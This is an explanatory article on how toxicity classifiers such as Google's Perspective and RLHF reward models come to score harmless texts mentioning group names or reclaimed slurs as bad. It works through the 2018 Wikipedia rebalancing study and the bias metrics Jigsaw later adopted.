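# False positives on group names and reclaimed slurs in hate-speech classifiers and reward models

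## What toxicity classifiers and reward models do, and how a group name can count against a text

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that scores how likely readers are to find a text abusive. Websites use such models because they receive more comments than their moderators can read. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, trained an early one on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high scores to insults, as intended, but also to the sentence "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, a Jigsaw paper by Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), traced the error to the training data, where "gay" had occurred so often in abusive comments that the word alone pushed the score up.

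Identity terms are words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "black". A model has identity-term bias if it tends to score texts differently because of which identity term they contain, regardless of what they say about the group. Identity-term devaluation is identity-term bias in which the term makes the score worse. It can occur in toxicity classifiers and in reward models, which developers use to score how good a chatbot's replies are when training it.

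### Scores, thresholds and errors

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments and have people label them. Jigsaw's raters marked each comment as toxic or non-toxic, where toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to bring its score for each comment closer to the label. The model learns from these labelled comments rather than from a list of bad words, and after many adjustments it can score comments that were not in the training data. Hate-speech classifiers work the same way but target only attacks on people for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion.

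Perspective, the free scoring service that Jigsaw launched in 2017, returns a number between 0 and 1. Vasserman's 2019 slides, *Conversation—AI*, include the example "Shut up. You're an idiot!" with a toxicity score of 0.9. In the same slides, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scores 0.82 on a model trained without any correction for bias.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical history of the service, argues that the score measures neither the severity of a comment nor the share of raters who would object to it. Jigsaw set the scale on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real comment section. The paper rejects an explanation quoted in a GitHub discussion, that a score of 0.8 means eight people in ten would find the comment toxic. The film festival example also casts doubt on that explanation, since it is hard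 to believe that eight readers in ten would take offence at the announcement.

A website that acts on the score has to pick a threshold, the score above which it treats a text as abusive. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for comment software that news sites run, gives a default of 0.8. A site using that default would treat the festival sentence as abusive if a classifier scored it at 0.82.

Any threshold can produce two kinds of error, false positives and false negatives. Suppose a classifier gives five harmless comments scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.85, and four abusive comments scores of 0.60, 0.82, 0.90 and 0.95. The harmless comment that scores 0.85 is "I am a gay man". With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier wrongly flags one of the five harmless comments, a false positive rate of 20%, and misses one of the four abusive comments, a false negative rate of 25%. Raising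 the threshold to 0.87 stops the classifier from flagging "I am a gay man", but it then misses half of the abusive comments.

Error rates change with the threshold, so researchers also use AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on one. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect AUC is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The nine comments make twenty such pairs (four abusive times five harmless). Two pairs are in the wrong order because "I am a gay man" scores 0.85, higher than the abusive comments at 0.60 and 0.82. The other eighteen are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.90. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, prefer measures of this kind because sites apply the same scores at many different thresholds, or use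 them only to rank comments.

The classifier flagged the only harmless comment in the invented set that contains the word "gay", so its false positive rate for comments with that word is 100%, even though its AUC of 0.90 looks respectable. An overall figure can easily hide this, so studies of identity-term bias compute their measures separately for each term.

### Reward models

A chatbot begins as a language model trained to continue text. Developers then train it to give replies that people want, and one widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: developers train a language model that can follow a user's question, fit a reward model to collected human preferences, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its replies higher.

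Each preference is recorded as a preference pair, two replies to the same prompt with one marked chosen and the other rejected. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen reply suggests a polite apology with a new date, while the rejected one begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

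A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns a prompt and a reply into a single number, S. Training relies on an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \sigma\big(S(\text{chosen}) - S(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

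The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For each pair, training tries to make the following loss small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(S(\text{chosen}) - S(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If both replies have the same score, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen reply leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the weights more strongly to raise the chosen reply's score and lower the rejected one's.

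Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would leave all these losses unchanged. A reward score therefore has no natural zero and no threshold at which a reply becomes bad, and "false positive" has no exact counterpart for reward models. Researchers can instead compare the scores of a counterfactual pair, two texts that differ only in the identity term. A consistent gap between those scores is evidence of bias.

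The chatbot then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This repeats for thousands of batches or more, and no person checks each score, so a small quirk in the reward model can influence the chatbot many times. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is now only one part of the training that follows the first stage. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on preference pairs, but this doesn't correct any skew in the pairs.

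### How a name becomes evidence

In both kinds of model, a name that appears mostly in bad examples counts as evidence that a text is bad, unless the data contain enough harmless uses for the model to learn the difference. This can happen even when the labels are correct. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a short account of the Perspective case, reports that the Jigsaw team had audited its raters' labels before users found the problem. A second audit then showed that most of the training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic, and that those labels were correct. The data lacked enough ordinary sentences containing the same terms.

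A model can learn to count a group name against a text even when the training labels are accurate. Suppose a hundred training comments contain "gay" and ninety of them are abusive. A model that gives all hundred a high score is right about ninety. Learning what the surrounding words say about gay people is much harder and would correct only the other ten. Borkan and colleagues observe that unconstrained machine learning systems will often learn the simplest association that predicts the labels. The network that Dixon and colleagues trained could use context, but with so few harmless examples, little in its training required it to.

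Suppose, as a simplification, that a reward model's score were the sum of a weight for each word in the reply. A group name that occurs equally often in both replies would cancel out of the difference S(chosen) − S(rejected) in the pairwise loss, so the pair would not affect the name's weight. Now take a prompt that asks for a cruel joke about Muslims. The rejected reply tells the joke and uses the word "Muslim" four times, while the chosen reply declines without using it. Lowering the weight of either the insulting words or "Muslim" reduces the loss, so this pair doesn't show which words made the reply worse. A pair in which the chosen reply discusses Muslims helpfully and the rejected one avoids the subject would help separate them, because lowering the weight of "Muslim" would increase the loss on that pair. Real reward models are far more flexible, but they have the same ambiguity if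 pairs of the second kind are scarce.

Whether they are scarce is not well established. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that open reward models gave some group names very low scores. They suggested scarcity as the cause, explicitly comparing the models to hate-speech classifiers, but they inferred it from the scores and did not count names in the training pairs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), an analysis of a public set of preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic, offers some indirect support. More toxic replies were more likely to be rejected, though the toxicity scores of preferred and rejected replies overlapped heavily. This is weak evidence about names, because toxicity is different from mentioning a group. The toxicity scores also came from an automatic tool, Detoxify, so any bias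 in how it scores identity terms would affect the result.

The preference pairs may not be the whole cause either. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical pairs but started from different language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The Gemma versions gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama versions to words about achievement and freedom. The experiments tested values, not group names, but they show that a reward model can inherit leanings from the text its underlying language model was trained on. A low score for a group name could also come from that text.

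### Names, dialects and reclaimed slurs

Identity-term bias depends on the groups a text mentions, not directly on who wrote it. Vasserman's slides stress that the subgroups in Jigsaw's tests are the identities mentioned in the comment, not those of its author or recipient. The bias can therefore affect a straight journalist's report on a gay film festival but not a gay man's writing about the weather.

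Unlike bias against group names, bias against a dialect can lower the score of a text that mentions no group. VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* reports that a 2019 University of Washington paper found Perspective more likely to label tweets from Black users offensive than tweets from white users. For reward models, *Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents bias against African American Language, including cases in which a model's choice between two replies flipped when the dialect changed. The data problem may also differ. The word "gay" appeared too often in toxic Wikipedia comments, whereas *Rejected Dialects* presents partial evidence that African American Language is rare in preference data of any kind. Adding harmless sentences about Black people in standard English would do little to correct a model trained on hardly any text in the dialect.

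Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt, are harder for a model to handle than group names. "Muslim" is usually a neutral word, and a model with enough examples can learn that. The f-word is an insult from most speakers but can be a term of affection between two gay friends, and a friend and an abuser may type the same sentence. Perspective scores text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, so it must give that sentence the same score in both cases. Hartmann and colleagues list the over-moderation of reclaimed slurs among the failures that occur when meaning depends on context. More training examples can help only where the rest of the sentence shows who is speaking ("as a gay man, I...").

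The boundaries between group names, dialect and reclaimed slurs are not sharp. Many people today use "queer" as a plain identity term, while others use it as a slur, and a single post can name a group, use its dialect and include a reclaimed slur. But a good result on a test that varies only the group name is no evidence about how a model treats dialect or reclaimed words.

### Biased scores and unfair outcomes

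How a biased score affects people depends on how a website uses it. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that scores every comment containing "gay" above a threshold, whether or not the comment is toxic. If a website automatically removes comments above the threshold, people will struggle to discuss anything to do with gay life there. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" are published sooner, which disadvantages people who wrote about something else. If the site publishes the whole batch at once after review, the same biased scores may cause no unfairness to commenters.

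Sites often fall between these cases. Under the default settings Coral describes, a commenter whose text scores above 0.8 first sees a warning that it may be toxic and gets a chance to change it. If the new version still scores above the threshold, the software withholds it until a moderator decides. A harmless comment about a gay film festival would probably appear eventually, but only after a delay and a warning to its author that it might be toxic. Some authors will presumably reword the comment or give up, and a count of removed comments would miss them.

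Reward models can cause harm less directly than toxicity classifiers, because their scores are used to train a chatbot rather than to remove comments. Christian, Kirk and colleagues worry that a chatbot trained on these scores will steer away from groups whose names lower its score, an effect they call linguistic erasure. They also say it is unclear how much of the pattern survives training, which normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. Low reward scores for a group's name are therefore a reason to test the finished chatbot, but they don't show how it will behave.

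## The 2018 Wikipedia study: counting, testing and rebalancing group names

Jigsaw released Perspective in February 2017 with a public demo that scored any sentence a user typed. People found strange results within a day. MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017) reported scores of 72% for "Jews are human" and 81% for "Rape is a horrible crime", and argued that the system responded to particular words and phrases but not to their meaning. Quartz's *Alphabet's hate-fighting AI doesn't understand hate yet* reported a high score for "garbage truck". Jigsaw acknowledged the problem and stressed that the software was still in an "alpha stage".

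The "garbage truck" error does not involve a social group, so these early reports did not show whether group names were a special problem. Tests in August 2017 compared sentences that differed only in the group they named. In *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a post on ConceptNet's language-technology blog, "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 37% and the same sentence about Islam scored 66%. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 9%, and the version with Mexican food scored 29%.

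That month the magazine Wired ranked American places by the toxicity of their online comments, and Vermont was the worst state. The ranking used 92 million comments from the platform Disqus, which relied on Perspective to decide what was toxic. Jessamyn West, a Vermont librarian who had helped run a large discussion site, tried the demo to see what the ranking measured. In Vermont Public's *Making Sense Of Data In The News* (2017), West suggested that Vermonters might just talk more about social justice: "Talking about gay people doesn't necessarily mean you're fighting about gay people." Wired refused to release its data, so outsiders could not check.

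West's results reached a wide audience through Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017), which reported a score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman". Jiang (2020), in *A Critical Audit of Accuracy and Demographic Biases within Toxicity Detection Tools*, tabulated the August 2017 scores on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. "I am a man" scored 0.20, "I am a woman" 0.42, "I am a gay man" 0.57, "I am a white man" 0.66 and "I am a black man" 0.80. Evidently, words for a majority group could raise the score too. Jiang also pointed out that the effects weren't additive. Changing "man" to "woman" added 0.22 to the score of the plain sentence but only 0.09 to that of the one with "gay".

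Jigsaw told Engadget that it expected false positives and that they would become rarer as the system improved. *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) reported a more specific explanation from a person familiar with the company: comments containing such phrases were very likely to also contain swearing or other offensive language. In a study presented at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics, Dixon and colleagues quantified this pattern and tried to remove the cause of the false positives.

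### Counting names in the training data

The study used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 127,820 for training and 31,866 for testing. Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 common identity terms by hand and counted how often each occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

Those two percentages don't yet give the number that matters most to a classifier, which is the share of comments containing "gay" that are toxic. The paper doesn't report that share, but anyone can estimate it given the overall rate of toxic comments. That rate was 9.6% in the test set. The test comments came from the same pool as the training comments, so it is reasonable to assume a similar rate in both. The calculations that follow rest on that assumption and are not the paper's own:

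$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{"gay"}) = \frac{P(\text{"gay"}\mid\text{toxic})\times P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{"gay"})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

Of the 127,820 comments, 9.6% (about 12,270) were toxic, and 3% of those toxic comments (about 368) contained "gay". About 639 comments contained the word in total, so roughly 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic, six times the overall rate.

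A likelihood ratio, which divides a word's frequency in toxic comments by its frequency in harmless ones, shows more clearly how strongly the word indicates toxicity. "Gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and 0.23% of harmless ones (271 comments), a ratio of about 13. For a model with no other information about a comment, the word would multiply the odds of toxicity by about 13. The published percentages look rounded to one significant figure, so the true share of comments with "gay" that are toxic could be anywhere from about 44% to 75%, which is still far above the 9.6% for all comments.

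The same calculation gives very different results for other terms. The last two columns of this table are estimates based on the same assumed 9.6% toxic rate.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Comments containing it | Of these, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 639 | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 77 | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 256 | 38% |
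| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 51 | 24% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 26 | 19% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 128 | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 895 | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 767 | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 38 | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 38 | 3% |

These estimates don't fit well with Google's later statement that most training comments with identity terms were toxic. Only "gay" has a toxic share clearly above half. The paper gives figures for thirteen terms, the ten above plus "atheist", "feminist" and "islam", and the toxic share across all thirteen is about a quarter (counting a comment twice if it contains two of the terms). Google may have had a different set of comments or terms in mind. The explanation holds even without a majority, because a word that doubles the chance of toxicity is useful to a model that has few other clues.

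### Adding harmless text

The data had too few harmless comments containing these group names, so Dixon and colleagues added more harmless text that contained them. Finding it on Wikipedia's discussion pages would have been slow and expensive because such comments were rare there. The team instead took passages from Wikipedia's articles and assumed they were harmless. To check this assumption, they had 1,000 of the passages labelled, and 99.5% were non-toxic. The method therefore needs almost no new human labelling.

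For each term, the aim was to add enough harmless passages to bring its toxic share down to the rate for the whole dataset. If that rate was 9.6%, the 368 toxic comments containing "gay" required a total of about 3,830 comments with the term. The data held about 639, leaving a shortfall of roughly 3,200. The assumed toxic rate cancels out of this figure, which equals the 127,820 comments in the dataset multiplied by the difference between the term's frequency in toxic comments (3%) and in all comments (0.5%). Because those percentages are rounded, the shortfall could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 3,900.

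Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages. Applying the same formula to every over-represented term in their published figures gives about 4,900, close to the actual total. By this estimate, they added around two thirds of the new passages to rebalance the word "gay".

The team balanced the data separately for comments of different lengths, and found this especially important. Toxic comments tend to be short, and the classifier's scores were sensitive to length. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which slides small pattern detectors along the text a few words at a time. If all the added passages had been long, the model could have learned to treat "gay" as harmless in a long paragraph but still as a sign of toxicity in a five-word comment like "I am a gay man".

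Encyclopedia articles are calm, edited and free of insults, so adding any article text to the training data might improve a toxicity classifier, whichever group names it contains. Dixon and colleagues tested this with a control model whose training data included 4,620 random article passages instead of the selected ones. According to Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the guide to the study's code, these passages were about as long as the selected ones. Comparing the two models therefore isolates the effect of the choice of passages fairly well. The team trained the baseline, control and mitigated models ten times each, because the same network trained twice on the same data can give somewhat different scores.

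### Template sentences and equality difference

The ordinary test comments couldn't show whether the fix worked. If "bisexual" is as rare in them as in the training data, only about ten of the 31,866 comments contain it, far too few to estimate an error rate reliably. Dixon and colleagues built a second test set from template sentences with a gap for an identity term. Harmless templates included "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "[term] people are just like everyone else", and toxic ones included "I hate all [term]". Filling the gaps with many terms produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic.

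Every term appears in the same sentences equally often, so if the classifier flags harmless sentences with "gay" more often than harmless sentences with "tall", the surrounding words can't be the reason.

To count errors, the team needed a threshold for each model. It chose the one at which the false positive rate equals the false negative rate on the ordinary test comments. It then applied that threshold to the template sentences and calculated both error rates for each term. The definition of bias in the paper is a relative one: a model is biased if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. The summary measure follows from that:

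$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|$$

Here T is the set of terms, FPR is the false positive rate on the whole template set, and FPR with a subscript t is the rate on sentences containing the term t. If there were only three terms, with false positive rates of 30%, 10% and 5%, the overall rate would be 15%. The gaps would be 15, 5 and 10 points, and the equality difference would be their sum, 0.30. It is zero only if the false positive rate is the same for every term. The false negative equality difference is calculated the same way.

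This summary loses some information. Taking absolute values discards the sign of each gap, so a term the model flags too rarely adds as much as one it flags too often. A model that wrongly flagged half the harmless sentences for every term would get a perfect score of zero.

### Pinned AUC

Unlike equality difference, ordinary AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, but it can miss the bias completely. Dixon and colleagues showed this with an invented model that scores comments containing "tall", "average" or "short" and gives noticeably higher scores to every comment with "short", whether toxic or harmless.

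The AUC is 0.93 for each of the three words when calculated separately. Raising all the scores for "short" together doesn't change their order, so the AUC for that group stays the same. The AUC for the three groups combined falls to 0.79, because harmless comments with "short" now score above many toxic comments with "tall" or "average". The combined AUC is evidence of a problem, but it isn't enough to identify which word is responsible.

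Pinned AUC mixes the two approaches. For each term t, it takes a sample of comments containing the term and adds an equally large sample from the full set of comments, D. It then calculates the ordinary AUC on the mixture:

$$pD_t = s(D_t) + s(D), \quad |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|, \qquad \text{pAUC}_t = \text{AUC}(pD_t)$$

The function s draws a sample. In the example, pinned AUC is 0.84 for "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short", correctly identifying "short" as the word with the shifted scores. As with the error rates, the team summarised these values by summing the absolute differences between each term's pinned AUC and the AUC on the full template set. Jigsaw researchers later criticised pinned AUC and switched to other measures.

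### Results

The selected passages reduced all three measures of bias, and the random passages reduced none of them.

| Model | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, false negatives | Equality difference, pinned AUC | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.13 | 36.73 | 6.37 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Control (random passages) | 77.72 | 36.91 | 6.84 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
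| Mitigated (selected passages) | 52.94 | 30.73 | 4.07 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The false positive figures are too large for each to describe a single trained model. The paper's charts cover 50 terms. With every term equally common, the overall rate is the average of the 50 individual rates, and the gaps from that average can't add up to more than 25. The most likely explanation is that each figure adds together the ten training runs, though this is an inference from the arithmetic and the paper doesn't say so. *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo*, a notebook by the same team (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018), makes this more plausible because it also groups several training runs of a model into a "family" and gives one figure for the family.

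If that is right, the baseline's false positive equality difference was about 7.4 per run, or 15 percentage points for a typical term, and the mitigated model's was about 5.3, or 11 points. Adding 3.6% more training data reduced the difference by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Most of the measured gap remained, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that performance was not completely uniform across terms.

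The control supports their explanation. Extra article text by itself didn't help, so the improvement came from passages chosen for the names in them. The notebook covers three runs of each model and squares the gaps so that large ones count for more. On that measure, the control scored 0.076, considerably worse than the baseline's 0.036, while the mitigated model scored 0.016. With so few runs, the control's poor result may be partly chance.

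All the added passages were harmless, so a model trained on them could become less likely to flag comments containing "gay" and start to miss attacks on gay people. The false negative equality difference fell by 16%, which shows that misses became more even across terms but not that they became fewer. The rise in AUC on the template sentences, from 0.952 to 0.960, is better evidence on that point, since it means the mitigated model separated hateful sentences from harmless ones slightly better than the baseline did.

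### Why "bisexual" scored high too

A word's frequency in toxic comments does not fully explain its false positive rate. By the estimates above, about 38 training comments contained "bisexual" and perhaps one of them was toxic. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, so on frequency alone the word should have lowered the odds of toxicity and been one of the safest terms on the list. But the paper's chart of false positive rates starts with "queer", "bisexual", "transgender", "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and ends with "japanese" and "middle eastern". "Bisexual" comes ahead of "gay", even though "gay" was far more common in toxic comments.

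Dixon and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the design of their classifier suggests an answer. The instructions in the code guide include downloading GloVe embeddings before training. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a word, computed in advance from a very large body of other text. Google's *Text embedding models contain bias* (2018) explains that these models place words with similar meanings near each other. "Bisexual", "gay" and "lesbian" occur in similar sentences, so their embeddings are presumably similar.

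These numbers are the only information the network has about the word. Suppose that training on 639 comments with "gay", most of them toxic, produces a detector that responds strongly to the numbers for "gay". It will also respond to similar numbers, including those for "bisexual". Training could correct this if there were many harmless comments with "bisexual", but 37 of them among 127,820 have very little effect. A rare word would then get much of its score from more common words with similar numbers.

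The rest of the chart fits this account fairly well. The top six terms all concern sexuality or gender, although their estimated toxic shares range from 3% to 58%. "Heterosexual" was about as rare as "bisexual", and its toxic share was nearly as low. It ranks 22nd of the 50 terms, well below "bisexual" but above "muslim" and "white", which both had higher toxic shares. That would make sense if some of its score came from "homosexual" and less from "gay". However, "sikh" and "teenage" rank seventh and eighth, and it is hard to see how the score for "sikh" could come from words about sexuality.

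A rare word can also get a bad score in other ways. The embeddings may carry prejudice from the text they were trained on, and the classifier would then inherit it even if its training comments were well balanced. ConceptNet argued that this was happening in Perspective, because common embeddings associate Islam, Mexicans and typically Black first names with negative words. The Perspective team replied that its system had no inherent bias against such names. It said that names like "DeShawn" weren't in the system's vocabulary, and that the higher scores came from how the system handled unknown words. Such a system may treat all unknown words alike, and many unknown words in angry comments are probably misspelled insults, so a name like "DeShawn" could still raise a comment's score.

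A direct test would be to remove the comments containing "gay" from the training data, retrain the network and see whether the score for "bisexual" drops. Dixon and colleagues didn't run one, so the influence of neighbouring words is the most plausible explanation but hasn't been established.

The fix starts from counts, and "bisexual" had no overall shortage of harmless comments, so the procedure had little or no reason to add passages for it. The term may have benefited anyway, because articles that mention gay people often mention bisexual people in the same sentence, and if bad associations spread between neighbouring words, good ones should too. But a developer who only counted words in the training data would have missed that "bisexual" was one of the worst-affected terms, which only tests of the trained model's scores revealed.

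### What templates and word lists miss

Template sentences are short, grammatical and blunt. Real comments are longer and messier, and the abusive ones often lack an obvious signal such as "I hate". A model can learn to handle "I am a [term] person" and still misclassify a long argument about gay marriage. This seems to have happened with Perspective. Vasserman's 2019 slides report real improvement on template sentences between an early and a later version, but mixed results on real comments. Half of the template sentences are also toxic, compared with about a tenth of the Wikipedia comments. Error rates on the template set are useful for comparing terms, but they don't predict how many harmless comments a website would wrongly flag.

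The study's code includes a test that replaces each identity term in real Wikipedia comments with another chosen at random. If a model does worse on the altered comments than on the originals, that suggests it was relying on the particular names rather than the content. The altered comments are more natural than templates, though some swaps produce nonsense, such as changing "Catholic" to "teenage" in a comment about the history of the Catholic Church. Borkan and colleagues later kept the template set and added nearly two million real comments, with labels for the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them.

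The word list includes "black" and "white", which name colours as well as groups, so the 767 comments estimated to contain "black" must include some about black holes or black-and-white photographs. If those are mostly harmless, the toxic share of comments about Black people is higher than the estimated 11%, and counting the word understates the problem. Dixon and colleagues gave this pair as an example of what future methods should handle better.

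The templates quoted in the paper also each have only one slot for a term, so they can't test combinations such as "gay black woman", which received some of the highest scores in the 2017 tests.

A test built on a fixed list of words can find bias only in those words. In ConceptNet's tests, "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4% and the same greeting with "Shaniqua" scored 21%, but the 2018 study's list contains no first names. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) found similar shifts with the names of celebrities. "I hate Justin Timberlake" got a toxicity score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" got 0.69. Dixon and colleagues hoped that later work would find the affected terms automatically or do without a list. Some later methods, including those in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019), change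 the training procedure rather than the data, but a method that swaps one identity term for another still needs a list of words to swap.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that measures of the disparity between groups can be statistically biased, and can suggest a large disparity where there isn't one. An equality difference can have this problem because it adds up the gaps without their signs, so random errors in the terms' rates can't cancel out, and even a perfectly fair model would score above zero on a finite test. With 77,000 sentences and 50 terms, there are about 770 harmless sentences per term, so chance alone should shift each rate by only a point or two, much less than the typical gap of 15 points. However, the sentences repeat a limited number of templates, and a different set of templates could change the rates by more than a point or two.

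## Google's Perspective: retraining, new metrics and closure

Jigsaw applied the same remedy to Perspective, its live service. The first public model was TOXICITY@1, and by early 2019 the latest was TOXICITY@6, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless text containing group names. To find out whether this helped commenters, the team needed a measure of bias that worked on real comments. It had proposed pinned AUC in 2018 but abandoned it within about a year.

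### Why Jigsaw gave up pinned AUC

Pinned AUC tests a model on a mixture in which half the comments contain a given term and half are a sample of all comments. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), the same team warned that the measure can obscure bias unless the share of toxic comments is carefully controlled. For example, deleting half of the harmless template sentences that contain "gay" could raise pinned AUC for "gay" without any change to the model or its scores, because the test would have fewer of the sentences the model gets wrong.

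This happens because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four ordinary AUCs. AUC compares a toxic comment with a harmless one, and each can come from either half of the mixture. In the template set, half the sentences for every term are toxic, so each of the four AUCs has a weight of 25%. Suppose, using invented values, that three of them are perfect and the fourth, which compares harmless "gay" sentences with toxic sentences from the general sample, is 0.48. Pinned AUC is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.87. After the deletion, two thirds of the "gay" sentences are toxic, so "gay" sentences make up 4/7 of the toxic sentences in the mixture but only 2/5 of the harmless ones. The weight of the fourth AUC drops to 3/7 × 2/5, or about 17%, and pinned AUC rises to 0.91.

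If a model scored all groups alike, the four AUCs would be equal and their weights wouldn't matter, so pinned AUC doesn't show bias in a model that has none. When a model is biased, pinned AUC misstates the size of the bias, which makes comparisons between groups unreliable. This problem mostly doesn't affect the 2018 results on template sentences, because the share of toxic sentences was the same for every term. In real comments, the share varies. In the collection that Jigsaw released in 2019, 28% of the comments mentioning gay people were toxic, compared with 14% of those mentioning women.

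Borkan and colleagues also objected to measuring bias with any single number. Different kinds of bias can mask one another, and a developer who sees a poor value doesn't know what to fix.

### Five measures instead of one

Their replacements divide the test comments into those that mention a group (the subgroup) and all the rest (the background). Three of the five measures are ordinary AUCs on different selections of comments. Suppose a classifier gives sixteen comments these invented scores:

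| Comments | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning gay people | 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.95, 0.98 |
| Background | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 |

Subgroup AUC uses only the first row. Every toxic comment about gay people scores higher than every harmless one, so all sixteen pairs are in the right order and subgroup AUC is a perfect 1.0. In the background row, every toxic comment also scores higher than every harmless one.

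BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic) compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments from the background. The toxic comments at 0.45 and 0.50 each outscore one of the four harmless comments about gay people, the one at 0.60 outscores two, and the one at 0.90 outscores all four. The model therefore ranks eight of the sixteen pairs correctly, which gives a BPSN AUC of 0.50. At that value, its scores are no better than chance at distinguishing ordinary remarks about gay people from insults aimed at somebody else.

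BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") makes the reverse comparison, toxic comments about the group against harmless background comments. Here it is 1.0.

| Measure | Harmless comments from | Toxic comments from | Value here | Fault behind a low value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | 1.00 | The model can't separate toxic from harmless comments about the group |
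| BPSN AUC | Subgroup | Background | 0.50 | Harmless comments about the group score too high (false positives) |
| BNSP AUC | Background | Subgroup | 1.00 | Toxic comments about the group score too low (false negatives) |

No single threshold separates the toxic comments from the harmless ones in this set of sixteen. At 0.42 the classifier catches all the abuse but also flags three of the four harmless comments about gay people. At 0.75 it flags no harmless comments but misses three of the four toxic background comments. If a classifier treats identity terms as signs of toxicity, the bias should therefore appear mainly as a low BPSN AUC. BPSN AUC doesn't use toxic comments about the group, so adding or removing them has no systematic effect on it.

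The other two measures are average equality gaps. They compare comments with the same label: toxic with toxic, or harmless with harmless.

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{subgroup comment scores higher than background comment}) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means neither subgroup nor background comments tend to score higher. Borkan and colleagues call the gap "positive" for toxic comments and "negative" for harmless ones, whatever its sign. In the example, every harmless comment about gay people scores higher than every harmless background comment, so the gap for harmless comments is 0.5, the maximum. For toxic comments, the comment about gay people scores higher in fourteen of the sixteen comparisons, so the gap is 0.375.

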